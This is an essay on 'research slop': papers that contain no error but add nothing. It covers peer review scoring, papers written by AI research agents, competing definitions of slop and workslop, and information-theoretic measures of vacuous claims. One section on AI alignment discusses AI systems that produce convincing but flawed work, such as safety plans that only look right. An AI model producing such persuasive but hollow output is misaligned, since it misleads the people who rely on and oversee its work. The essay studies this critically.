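# Research slop: low quality in research that contains no factual error

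## How research is judged, and why truth is not enough

Research slop is output that looks like a research contribution but gives its readers little or nothing, whether or not it is true. People still disagree about what "slop" means, though most use the word for AI output that looks finished but lacks substance. When such output contains errors, it is easy to criticize, because a reader can look up a fabricated citation or recompute a wrong number. Explaining what could be bad about a paper with no errors is harder, because it requires some idea of what research papers are for and how researchers judge them.

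### What a paper should add

A research paper's contribution is what it adds to what researchers in its field already knew or could do. It might be a theorem nobody had proved, a more efficient way of doing a familiar job, or evidence that a popular method fails. A student who works out a textbook theorem alone learns something but doesn't make a contribution, because the field already had the theorem.

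The addition can be small. *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), allows work of "modest" significance but excludes papers that wrongly claim novelty over published work or merely re-implement an existing idea. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) tells its 2026 reviewers that failing to beat the best existing results is not in itself a reason to reject a paper. The conference wants submissions to offer new knowledge and "sufficient value to the community".

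### Peer review and its scores

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference usually sends it out for peer review, in which other researchers in the same field criticise it and recommend for or against publication. In computer science, conferences have much of the importance that journals have in other fields. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, publishes its reviews, even those of rejected papers, so outsiders can study how reviewers judge papers.

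*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) describes how ICLR reviews papers. Three to five reviewers each write a summary of the paper, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and questions for the authors. The authors reply in a rebuttal, and the reviewers can then revise their scores before the organisers decide whether to accept the paper. In 2025, about 75 percent of scores stayed the same, and most of the changes were to scores for borderline papers.

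Each reviewer gives several separate scores:

- *Soundness*: whether the methods are right and the evidence supports the claims.
- *Presentation*: whether a reader can follow the paper.
- *Contribution*: whether the work adds something of value to the field.
- *Overall rating*: the reviewer's recommendation as a number. The permitted values were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in 2024 and 2025, and 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in 2026.

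Reviewers also state how confident they are. They often disagree on all of this, but the form lets them record that a paper is sound and clear but of little value. ICLR's guide also has separate questions for reviewers on whether the paper supports its claims and whether the work is significant.

The guide also contains a sample of a good negative review. The paper proposes a variant of temporal-difference learning, a standard way for a program to learn to predict future rewards. The reviewer lists mistakes, but also raises three objections that would stand even if every number in the paper were right: that most of the results are not statistically significant, that one experiment shows little difference from the ordinary method, and that the problem the paper tries to solve may just be a familiar one.

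Other venues separate soundness from significance in roughly the same way. On the review form of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, soundness covers proofs and experimental design, and significance has its own item. The two overlap a little, since an empirical improvement has to be well supported to earn the top grade for significance. In TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the most important criterion is whether the evidence supports the claims, and a separate one is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. The bar for value is deliberately low, so a correct paper that interests only a handful of people can be accepted.

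Falsehoods are easier to check for than a lack of value, because organisers can partly automate the search for them. In its retrospective on that year's reviewing, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions, 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, and an acceptance rate of 27.4 percent. To check that many papers, the organisers used software that extracted each submission's references and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. At least three people then examined each flagged paper, and the organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference. This kind of search cannot show whether a paper adds anything to its field.

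### Papers that AI systems write

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text. It can write prose and code, answer questions and operate other software. An AI research agent is a system that uses an LLM to carry out several steps of research, such as proposing an idea, running experiments and writing the paper. Much of the evidence about the quality of AI-written papers comes from two such agents and one conference.

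*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system built by Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and several university researchers. The system generates ideas, discards those too close to papers it finds in a literature search, writes and runs the code for experiments, fills in a conference template section by section, and reviews the result. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a side event that accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the three papers are not a random sample of the system's output. The team judged that none of them met the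 standard of the main conference, and its list of common failures begins with "naive or underdeveloped ideas", ahead of coding errors and inaccurate citations.

The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) is a better source of ordinary output. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the system nine suggested topics and let it choose its own projects, with separate sets of agents for ideation, planning, experiment and writing. Nobody intervened while a project was under way. The system produced 166 papers on 67 topics within AI, and the team kept the weak ones. The run began on 12 February 2026 and lasted more than 417 hours, or about two and a half hours per paper, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a separate study of part of the output. Volunteers then wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers, scoring soundness, presentation and contribution much as ICLR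 does. The reviews are not wholly independent, because the named reviewers include two of the system's developers.

Agents4Science 2025 was an online conference, organised by researchers at Stanford University and Together AI, at which AI systems served as reviewers and first authors and people could be co-authors. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), by a team that submitted a paper to the conference, describes it as the first venue to require AI authorship. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three LLM reviewers scored each complete submission, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. Many submissions had plain factual problems, and only about 44 percent had no references that the organisers' software flagged as possibly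 invented. But the organisers also mention "technically correct" outputs that human reviewers found lacking in creativity.

These collections matter because other researchers have built on them. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for instance, took all 390 of its AI-generated papers from FARS and Agents4Science. But the papers in them date from 2025 and early 2026, so they are weak evidence about what later systems can do. Yamada and colleagues found that the AI Scientist's papers improved as the underlying models did, at least as scored by their automated reviewer.

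### False but fruitful

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The proof was wrong, but Percy Heawood only found the error eleven years later.

MacTutor's *Alfred Bray Kempe*, an entry in an online history of mathematics, describes the two ideas in Kempe's attempted proof that four colours are enough for any map. Kempe observed that every map must contain a region with two, three, four or five neighbours, which makes these configurations *unavoidable*. He then argued that they are also *reducible*, meaning that if a map containing one of them needs five colours, some map with fewer regions must need five colours as well. If both steps hold, any map that needs five colours implies a smaller one, and so on until the maps have so few regions that four colours are obviously enough. No map that needs five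 colours can therefore exist. Kempe's reduction works for regions with up to four neighbours but fails for regions with five.

Heawood kept the ideas and used them to prove that five colours are always enough, as recounted in ETSU's lecture notes *The Five-Colour Theorem*. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by the same plan, using a far longer list of configurations and a computer to check 1,936 cases.

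The useful parts of Kempe's paper were largely the true parts, so truth still matters a great deal for each step of an argument. But the paper's main claim was false, and anyone who sorted papers by whether the main claim was true would have put Kempe's with the worthless ones. Something like this seems to have happened. The Royal Society's 1923 obituary of Kempe doesn't mention the paper, and MacTutor takes the omission as a sign of embarrassment.

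### True but empty: an invented paper

It is fairer to illustrate the opposite case with an invented paper than a real one. The invented paper is about training a program to classify images. Training changes the program's internal numbers in many small steps. The *learning rate* sets the size of the steps, and a *learning-rate schedule* is a rule for changing that size during training. In one well-known schedule, cosine decay, the learning rate starts high and falls along half a cosine wave. In the invented paper, the authors use exactly this schedule and call it "harmonic rate modulation".

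They report an accuracy of 76.4 percent, against 76.2 percent for another common schedule. Repeated runs of either method, identical except for their random starting points, differ by about half a point. The authors also add an equation:

$$\eta(t) = w(t)\,\eta_{\max} + \bigl(1 - w(t)\bigr)\,\eta_{\min}$$

Here $\eta(t)$ is the learning rate at step $t$, and $w(t)$ is a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. The learning rate is therefore a weighted average of its highest and lowest values. The abstract describes this as a "novel framework".

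Anyone who runs the invented paper's code gets the same numbers, and its citations are real. The paper reports that its runs scored 0.2 points higher, which they did, but never claims that its schedule causes higher accuracy. A strict reader might object to the word "novel". Writing that nobody had used this schedule before would be a plain error, but "novel framework" is a much weaker claim.

The invented paper and Kempe's proof sit at opposite corners of a small table:

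| | Substantive | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Heawood's proof that five colours are enough for any map | The invented paper: a renamed schedule and a gain smaller than the spread between runs |
| **False** | Kempe's 1879 proof, wrong in its main claim and the basis of later proofs | An Agents4Science submission with conflicting claims about its main finding |

The submission in the last cell concerned biomarkers, biological signs that help to predict the course of a disease. According to an LLM reviewer that Bianchi and colleagues quote, it contradicted itself over which biomarker was the best, SV2A or GRIN2A, and had impossible numbers in its figure captions. Both answers can't be right, and a reader has no way to tell which to believe. (Its place in the table rests on that review alone. The data behind it may be worth something to somebody.)

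Both properties come in degrees, and value can take a long time to show, as it did for Kempe's work. But a second name for cosine decay seems unlikely to become useful later.

The invented paper would probably do fairly well in review. It would pass ICLR's reference check, and its presentation could be excellent. A careful reviewer assessing soundness would ask for more runs, but the authors could answer that they had claimed nothing beyond the runs they made. The paper might even count as a contribution under the definition Tang and colleagues use for FARS, which treats a clearly stated hypothesis and an attempt to test it as the unit of research. They also want the work to be well motivated, but a fluent introduction can supply a motive for almost anything. That leaves the contribution score, and a reviewer who gives a low one ought to be able to explain what is wrong with a paper that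 contains no false sentence.

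## What "slop" and "workslop" mean

A reviewer might dismiss the invented paper as slop. But people who have tried to define the word disagree about whether it means that a machine wrote the text, that nobody worked hard on it, that it is bad, that nobody asked for it, or that there is too much of it. The invented paper is slop under some of these definitions and not under others, and sometimes the answer depends on facts that aren't in the paper.

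### From pig feed to AI output

Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace "slop" to about 1400, when it meant waste or poor material; it later also meant animal feed. The earliest use they found in archives of 4chan, an anonymous online forum, dates from February 2010. During the 2010s, before there was much AI output, forum users applied the word to human-made films and other culture that they thought repetitive and lazily made. They began applying it to AI images once programs such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney could produce a picture from a typed description.

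Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, did a lot to spread the AI sense. HaystackID, a legal-technology company, quotes his post of May 2024, in which he compared slop with spam. Not all AI-generated content is slop, he wrote, but the word fits content that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". The comparison puts the fault in the sending. An unwanted advertisement is still spam if the copywriting is excellent. (Willison wasn't the first to use the word this way. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, a literature review, credits an earlier post by a writer called "deepfates", who called slop the term for unwanted AI content.)

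Two dictionaries instead define slop by the low quality of the content, and neither mentions whether anyone wanted it. In June 2025 the Cambridge Dictionary added a sense of "slop" that covers internet content "of very low quality, especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". In December Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year and defined it as "digital content of low quality", usually produced "in quantity by means of artificial intelligence". The American Dialect Society also chose "slop" as its word of the year. Cambridge's "especially" allows for slop that people make, but Merriam-Webster's wording seems to require AI, though not large quantities.

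### Consent, quality and resemblance

Willison currently defines slop as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed", but he hasn't always kept to that definition. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions, to measure whether the replies changed minds. The researchers reviewed the replies before posting them, but Willison still called the experiment "grade A slop" because it was unrequested and undisclosed. He seems to have been most upset that the replies included invented personal histories, but his definition doesn't cover deception.

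The invented paper isn't slop in Willison's sense if its authors read the draft before submitting it. To be slop by Merriam-Webster's definition, it would have to be written by an AI and fall below some standard of quality for machine learning papers, which a general dictionary can't supply.

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, found no agreed definition when they built a taxonomy of slop from interviews with experts. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that a sharp boundary exists at all. They propose a *family resemblance*, meaning a set of features that members of a category tend to share, although no one feature decides membership. They list three:

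- *Superficial competence*: the output shows a competence that would take real skill to achieve without AI, but it lacks "underlying substance, craft, or communicative intent".
- *Asymmetric effort*: a simple prompt produces the output, with little or none of the effort that the same thing would take without AI. Some effort is compatible with this, such as trying several prompts to get a particular effect.
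- *Mass producibility*: the output suits a digital system that makes and distributes content for a mass audience, even if its maker intends a given item for one person.

Kommers and colleagues think slop has some value, because people want more specialised content than other people can afford to make for them, and slop fills some of the gap. They also point out that critics have been wrong about "low" culture before. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch, and Rockwell now has his own museum. In science, they say, researchers can use slop to publish, or try to publish, a string of incremental advances. This is a strange example, because an incremental advance is still an advance, and TMLR, for one, accepts work of modest significance. The invented paper would be a better example. Its equation and "novel framework" clearly give it superficial competence,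 though whether it has the other two features depends on how its authors wrote it.

Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that the main example in *Why Slop Matters* does not fit that paper's own definition of slop. In the example, a child uses AI to make a video of their father dancing in his underwear, which is funny mainly because it is their own father. They object that a private joke is not part of a flood of mass-produced content, and that the child has something specific to express.

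Kommers and colleagues can answer the objection about mass production, because they require only that slop be mass-producible and they expect some of it to be personal. The objection about intent is harder to answer, and it exposes a problem with superficial competence as a condition. A work can have substance, craft or communicative intent without having the others. The child's video has intent and perhaps no craft. A sincere, careful team could write a paper with plenty of both but no substance, which is what counts in research.

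Nishal and colleagues also reject satisfied preferences as the measure of value. They argue that people's consumption of slop does little to justify it, because platforms design their products to create demand for endless content. They also find little support for slop in the history of kitsch, since the same reasoning would rehabilitate spam and clickbait. They don't discuss research papers, but their argument about preferences applies there too. The invented paper satisfies an author who wants one more publication, but whether it is a contribution depends on what it gives the field.

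### Little exertion, and a burden on somebody else

The most recent of these definitions comes from two law professors at Boston University. Silbey and Hartzog, in *AI Slop*, an unpublished draft dated 6 September 2026, define slop as what an automated system that works by probabilities, such as an LLM, puts out when three things are true: producing it took little exertion, it "asymmetrically burdens recipients", and it tends to damage the cultural field that receives it. They treat each component as a matter of degree, so that one output can be sloppier than another:

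- *Negligible exertion* concerns how much thought, revision and judgement went into the output.
- *Asymmetrical imposition* concerns who makes up the shortfall. With slop it is the recipient, who reads twice, fills gaps and corrects errors that the sender didn't bother to catch.
- *Domain degradation* concerns whether such output, at scale and over time, wears away the practices of the field that receives it. Research is one of the three fields they examine, along with creative work and employment.

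The list does not include quality. HaystackID, whose summary of the draft is more detailed than its abstract, explains that a test of quality would count every clumsy first draft as slop but miss the polished report that nobody takes responsibility for. The definition also excludes some useful automation. Live translation in low-stakes settings and AI-generated earthquake alerts both take negligible effort and leave recipients to deal with the mistakes, but Silbey and Hartzog don't count either as slop, because neither degrades its field and both may improve it.

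So the hard cases depend mostly on domain degradation, which seems hard to judge without a view about quality. To say that a kind of paper degrades machine learning research, one has to know what good machine learning research looks like. The draft's own abstract describes slop as "harmful, inferior AI output". The definition is also hard to apply to a single paper. The invented paper would waste some reviewers' time, but it wouldn't degrade its field by itself. One would have to ask what would happen if thousands of researchers wrote papers like it, which is mostly a question about the field.

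### Workslop

Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues introduced the term "workslop" in the *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. They define it as content made with AI at work that "masquerades as good work" but has too little substance to move the task forward. Their examples of polished output include slides, long reports and non-experts' summaries of academic papers. If the content is unhelpful or incomplete, the recipient, usually a particular colleague, has to interpret, correct or redo it.

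The evidence came from a survey by the Stanford Social Media Lab and BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a workplace consulting company. According to HaystackID, they surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States, and 40 percent said they had received workslop in the previous month. Respondents said each incident took about two hours to deal with, and the researchers estimated the cost at $186 per employee per month. 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that workers also said they thought of the senders as less creative, capable and reliable than before.

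A headline figure of $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people depends on an assumption that BetterUp's page doesn't explain. HaystackID reconstructed it in two ways:

$$\$186 \times 12 \times 4{,}000 \approx \$8.9 \text{ million} \qquad\qquad \$186 \times 12 \times 10{,}000 \approx \$22.3 \text{ million}$$

The calculation on the left applies the monthly cost only to the 40 percent of staff who would have received workslop, and its result matches the headline figure of $9 million. The one on the right applies the cost to all staff. The $9 million figure therefore depends on $186 being the cost per recipient, although "per employee" suggests an average over the whole workforce.

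Both totals also rely on self-reports. To answer the survey, a worker had to judge that a colleague had used AI, judge that the result lacked substance, and remember how long it took to sort out. De Fine Licht (2026) points out in *AI Workslop* that the first two judgements are hard because a recipient has to distinguish workslop from both adequate AI-assisted work and ordinary bad work. A worker who already thinks poorly of a colleague may well see workslop in a report that a neutral reader would accept.

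de Fine Licht also reports a follow-up survey by Liebscher and colleagues (2026), with a representative sample of American desk workers. In that survey, 37.6 percent said that they had received such work in the past month, close to the earlier figure, and they estimated the cost at about 3.3 hours a month. More surprisingly, 52.5 percent admitted to having sent some. People have little reason to confess to this falsely, so the admissions are better evidence than the complaints that workslop exists, though they give no idea how often it happens. The survey also asked about AI-generated work that was "low-effort, low-quality, or unhelpful". With an "or" in the question, a quick and perfectly good summary could count.

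de Fine Licht, a philosopher of technology, draws a conceptual point from all this that matters more here than the percentages. Shirking is by definition a matter of withheld effort. Workslop isn't, because its definition mentions only the output and the tool. An overworked employee who did their best and a colleague who did nothing could send exactly the same hollow report. The angry recipient will tend to assume the second, and may be wrong. This puts workslop at odds with the definitions from Kommers and colleagues and from Silbey and Hartzog, which both look at how much effort went in.

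### What Reddit users call slop

The definitions so far come mostly from writers and academics. To see how other people use the word, Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, posted between January 2023 and early October 2025. One of them coded each item for the ideas it expressed and grouped the codes into themes, then both revised the grouping. An item could fall under several themes.

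The largest theme, with a count of 305, was faults in the content. Users complained about distorted faces and misspelt signs (108), cruelty and other moral offences (92), stories that made no sense (63) and false facts (39). Li and Banks also counted 110 items about platforms that kept recommending slop, 103 about resisting it or blaming somebody for it, and 80 about enjoyment or nostalgia. Some users liked slop, and a few praised particular videos as "high-quality" slop.

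In 35 items the complaint was about origin. Some users rejected an image because an AI had made it, even though they approved of its message, and one asked for a human artist to redraw it. Others defended work that combined AI material with a lot of human labour and objected to the label. Li and Banks include this disagreement in their definition of slop as AI-generated content that has faults in its makeup, that audiences argue over, and that "platform logics" make possible. They use "platform logics" to mean the ways sites pay for, automate and promote content.

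The study is a useful record of how people talk about videos and images, but it can't show whether slop has to come from AI. Every item in the sample contained the phrase "AI slop", so a user who called a human-made film just "slop" would not have appeared. The study also offers little help with polished text like the invented paper, which has no faults as easy to see as extra fingers or a collapsing plot. Li and Banks expect some of those visible faults to fade as the tools improve.

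### A different sense in AI alignment

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some researchers in this field use "slop" for AI work that persuades the people evaluating it without solving their problem. A typical case starts with a request for a new proof. The system returns a fluent argument, and only close reading shows that one step assumes the conclusion. (The complaint was about OpenAI's o1 and earlier models, which are now several generations old.)

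Their main worry is about safety research. Suppose a company asks an AI system how to control a far more capable future system. Nobody can safely test the answer by building the future system, so the company has to rely on how good the answer looks. If training has rewarded answers that people find convincing, the company may get a convincing plan that doesn't work, and act on it.

Critics object that "AI that produces slop" is just another name for an AI that isn't very good. If its safety ideas sound right but fail, they argue, its ideas for making AI more powerful should fail too, and the dangerous future system would never be built. The reply is that the two kinds of idea get different feedback. Engineers can often test an idea for improving performance and discard it within days if it fails, but a flaw in a safety plan may show up only much later. A system could therefore be strong where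 tests are quick and still produce slop where they aren't.

A weak system could answer "I don't know", which would at least warn the company. The critics doubt that this would help, since a company in a hurry might go ahead anyway. They may be right, but two systems that are equally unable to solve a problem can still differ in whether their output makes this clear, and the alignment researchers want a word for output that doesn't.

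However, most of what they have in mind is false, or at least fails to do what it claims. The invented paper would persuade some reviewers in much the same way as a proof that assumes its conclusion, but unlike the proof, it contains no error for a reader to find.

### Which conditions a definition for research needs

Three more invented papers can test the proposed conditions. In the first, a researcher throws together the paper on "harmonic rate modulation" in an afternoon without AI. In the second, a team spends six months on the same paper with an LLM, checking every number and rewriting every paragraph. In the third, a mathematician types one question into an LLM and gets back a short, correct proof of a useful theorem that nobody had proved.

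| Case | AI involved | Little effort | Gives the field something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless human paper | No | Yes | No |
| Laborious AI-assisted paper | Yes | No | No |
| Effortless AI proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*AI origin* is neither necessary nor sufficient for slop. The careless human paper is as empty as the laborious AI-assisted one, and the proof is valuable although an AI wrote it. Most people now use "slop" to mean AI output, but there are good reasons to leave AI out of the definition for research. Readers often can't tell whether an AI wrote a paper, and two papers with identical text give them identical information. A definition that required AI would also settle in advance part of the dispute over whether AI has produced a new kind of bad research.

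*Low effort* fails in the same way. The laborious paper took six months and still has no substance, while the proof took only a moment. Low effort may be a reason for suspicion, but a reader usually sees only the result. AI can also add bulk to research that does have substance. Gureckis Lab's *The cost of AI Over-Gloss* (2026) describes human research with dense, exhaustive analyses and too many figures, because each extra table now takes almost no effort to make with AI. The post distinguishes this "over-gloss" from slop because it is neither lazy nor subtly wrong.

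A *burden on readers* is no better a test. Willison quotes a Bluesky user who defines slop as anything that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. The effortless proof fits that definition if it takes a mathematician two days to check, but an empty paper that nobody opens puts no burden on readers.

*Being unrequested* hardly distinguishes one paper from another, because conferences invite submissions in general but rarely ask for a particular paper. The proof would be just as valuable if nobody had requested it, and a funder's commission would not improve the invented paper.

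*Volume* is harder to dismiss, because Nishal and colleagues hold that quantity is part of the concept. They argue that the ability to flood a space turns a difference in degree into a difference in kind. That is plausible for the harm slop does, and floods are obviously more likely when content is easy to produce. But a reviewer can't tell whether a paper is empty by counting the others. Quantity doesn't settle quality, since a system could produce a thousand sound and useful proofs and a person's only paper could be worthless.

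The remaining condition is *low quality*, which is necessary only in the sense that readers get nothing from the paper that they didn't already have. *On Slop*, an essay about AI writing, criticises people for using the word both for bad thinking and for a recognisable AI style. A paper can have that style and still report a real discovery. An error doesn't make a paper low quality in this sense either, since Kempe's proof had a fatal one and still gave Heawood most of what he needed.

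Even this isn't sufficient. Suppose the authors of the invented paper had posted their runs online as "notes on cosine decay, nothing new here". Readers would get just as little, but nobody would have much reason to complain. A definition for research therefore needs two conditions: the output has the look of a contribution, and it gives its readers little or nothing. Superficial competence comes closest to this among the published features, once it no longer requires AI and the missing ingredient is specifically substance. (Oh and colleagues have a definition of their own for scientific papers.)

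How much a paper offers depends on the reader. A clear explanation of cosine decay might be very useful to a student but contain nothing new for a specialist. For work presented as research, the relevant readers are those who already know the field.

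## Claims that are true but tell the reader almost nothing

Anyone who has trained an image classifier knows that the learning rate can affect its accuracy. A paper that presented this as a finding would be correct, but specialists would learn nothing from it. The claim is vacuous, meaning that it may be true but rules out almost nothing its readers thought possible. It could be true whether cosine decay is the best schedule, the worst or no different from the others. The claim that cosine decay beats every other common schedule by at least two points is much riskier, because it rules out nearly everything a specialist would expect and a single experiment could refute it.

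### Measuring what a claim rules out

In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed a way to measure how much a sentence rules out, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains. They start with every way the world could be, described in a formal language simple enough to keep the number finite. The content of a sentence $s$ is the set of possible worlds in which it is false. If $P(s)$ is the probability that the sentence is true, with every world equally likely, its information in bits is

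$$\mathrm{inf}(s) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(s)} = -\log_2 P(s)$$

A sentence carries one bit of information if it is true in half of the possible worlds, and two bits if it is true in a quarter of them.

Nobody can list the possible worlds for a machine learning paper. A more practical choice for $P(s)$ is the probability that a well-informed reader gave the claim before opening the paper. This changes the theory, because Bar-Hillel and Carnap deliberately set aside how informative a sentence is to a particular person, but it makes the formula usable. Compare a claim that readers already hold with probability 0.99 and one they hold with probability 0.05:

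$$-\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.014 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad -\log_2 0.05 \approx 4.3 \text{ bits}$$

If both are true, the unlikely one tells readers about 300 times as much.

The formula also measures how much information a claim loses through hedging. Suppose specialists give "this schedule improves accuracy" a probability of 0.2, so that it carries 2.3 bits. Weakening the claim to "this schedule may improve accuracy in some settings" raises the probability to perhaps 0.98 and reduces the information to 0.03 bits. Authors with weak evidence should hedge, but they can hedge a claim so much that no evidence would count against it.

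### Contradictions and exact numbers

A contradiction is false in every possible world, so the formula gives it infinite information. Floridi points out in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* that, by this measure, "a triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon". Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this. They never meant information to imply truth, and they described a contradiction as "too informative to be true".

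Floridi thinks the theory is wrong and that only true statements should count as information. He replaces probability with a distance, $\theta$, between a statement and the situation it describes. The distance is 0 for an exact description, 1 for a statement that is true whatever happens, and −1 for a contradiction. Informativeness is then $1 - \theta^2$, which is 1 for the exact description and 0 for the other two. If there are nine people in a library, "there is someone in the library" is true but far from the situation, and "there are 9 or 10 people" is much closer.

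Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that Floridi's theory doesn't remove the paradox even on its own terms. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, reject the requirement that information be true, and think the result looks paradoxical only to people who treat "information" and "informativeness" as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of why they might want to separate the two. A caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, but the false statement is more useful to the caterer.

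Research slop of this kind is mostly at the other end of the scale, where both theories give a score of zero to a statement that would be true whatever happened. Exact numbers are a bigger problem for the formula. The invented paper reports an accuracy of 76.4 percent. If a reader thought the twenty values from 75.5 to 77.4 were equally likely, each had a probability of 0.05, and the reported one carries 4.3 bits. That is as much as the surprising claim above carries, but the reader has learned only how some runs happened to turn out.

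### Would any reader do anything differently?

Besides being improbable, the information has to bear on something that readers care about. A simple test is whether anyone who knows the field would act or believe differently after reading the paper. Floridi mentions a stricter version from decision theorists, in which the more informative a claim is to somebody, the more that person should be willing to pay to find out whether it is true. Nobody choosing a learning-rate schedule would pay to learn that one schedule scored 0.2 points higher when repeated runs differ by half a point.

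The test seems to threaten some perfectly respectable work, starting with replications. Suppose specialists are 90 percent sure that a published effect is real, and somebody repeats the experiment well enough to settle the matter. If the effect appears again, the result carries only 0.15 bits. If it disappears, the result carries 3.3. Before anyone knows the outcome, the expected information is

$$0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

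A successful replication can look uninformative afterwards even though it was worth doing. It gives more confidence to someone who was about to spend a year building on the effect. An experiment that could only have come out one way provides no information, however carefully the researchers ran it.

Null results, which are findings of no effect, vary more in how much they tell the reader. A null result from a large experiment can be very informative if readers expected an effect. But an experiment too small to detect any plausible effect would probably have found nothing whether or not the effect was real, so its null result should hardly change readers' minds.

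Every claim in a literature survey may already be known to some specialist, but few specialists know the whole literature. A good survey can show that two results conflict or lead a reader to a method they would otherwise have missed. A survey that only strings abstracts together does neither. Textbooks are easier to defend because they aren't presented as new research.

### Bullshit in the speaker and in the text

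Philosophers have at least two definitions of "bullshit", and neither fits vacuous papers very well, though an impatient reader might use the word for them. Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, defines it by the speaker's indifference to truth. A liar has to care what the truth is in order to hide it, while a student bluffing about a book they haven't read doesn't care whether a given sentence is true. Bullshit "need not be false", Frankfurt writes in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, but the bullshitter does misrepresent what they are up to.

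In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen found that Frankfurt's account worked "quite badly" for obscure academic writing, the kind of bullshit that concerned him. He looked for the fault in the text instead, and argued that such bullshit is unclear and that nobody could make it clear. One sign is that a reader can add or remove a "not" without making the text any less plausible. Frankfurt replied, according to Prospect, that Cohen had never defined "clear", and that a text may seem obscure because it is original and complex.

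A person can fit one of the two accounts without fitting the other. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, points out that somebody who writes unclarifiable prose might care deeply about the truth, and that a speaker who is indifferent to it can be quite clear. A reviewer can check only Cohen's condition, that the prose can't be clarified, because the paper doesn't reveal whether its authors care about the truth.

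But Cohen's condition doesn't cover vacuous claims, which are often very clear. Adding a "not" even has the opposite effect on them, turning a safe claim into an absurd one such as "The learning rate cannot affect accuracy." The invented paper is also easy to clarify, because "harmonic rate modulation" just means cosine decay. If its authors believe in their framework, the paper isn't bullshit on either account. Practical Ethics allows that there may be other kinds of bullshit.

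Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) applied Frankfurt's idea to LLMs in a paper called *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Their main argument goes like this:

1. An utterance is bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. The speaker need not intend to deceive anyone.
2. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey the truth.
3. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text.
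4. Either way ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, so its output is bullshit.

They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is trying to do. They argue more tentatively that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit too, because its function is to imitate a person.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent, because only something that could have cared can be indifferent. Hicks and colleagues anticipated this objection. They concede that rocks care about nothing and aren't bullshitters, but point out that ChatGPT produces text that looks like assertions. They add that a person who passes off its output as their own work can supply the missing attitude. This is a fair reply, but it makes whether ChatGPT bullshits depend much more on what the text looks like and what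 the user wants than on the machine.

The premise about design is also open to challenge. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, published in Times Higher Education, a philosophical critic says that Hicks and colleagues misunderstand both Frankfurt's moral project and the technology. Even they accept that a true sentence will often be a likely one. Developers who reward a system only for proofs that a checker accepts have designed it at least partly to be correct.

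Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right. Even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't help sort papers by quality, because it applies equally to a correct proof of an important theorem and a paper on harmonic rate modulation if the same LLM wrote both.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Truth and value are easiest to separate in mathematics, because a computer can check some proofs completely. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows. If the formal theorem matches what its author meant, there is little room for error. But Lean will also certify that 48,317 + 5 = 48,322, along with a million similar sums. All of them would be correct, and most would be new in the sense that nobody has written them down before.

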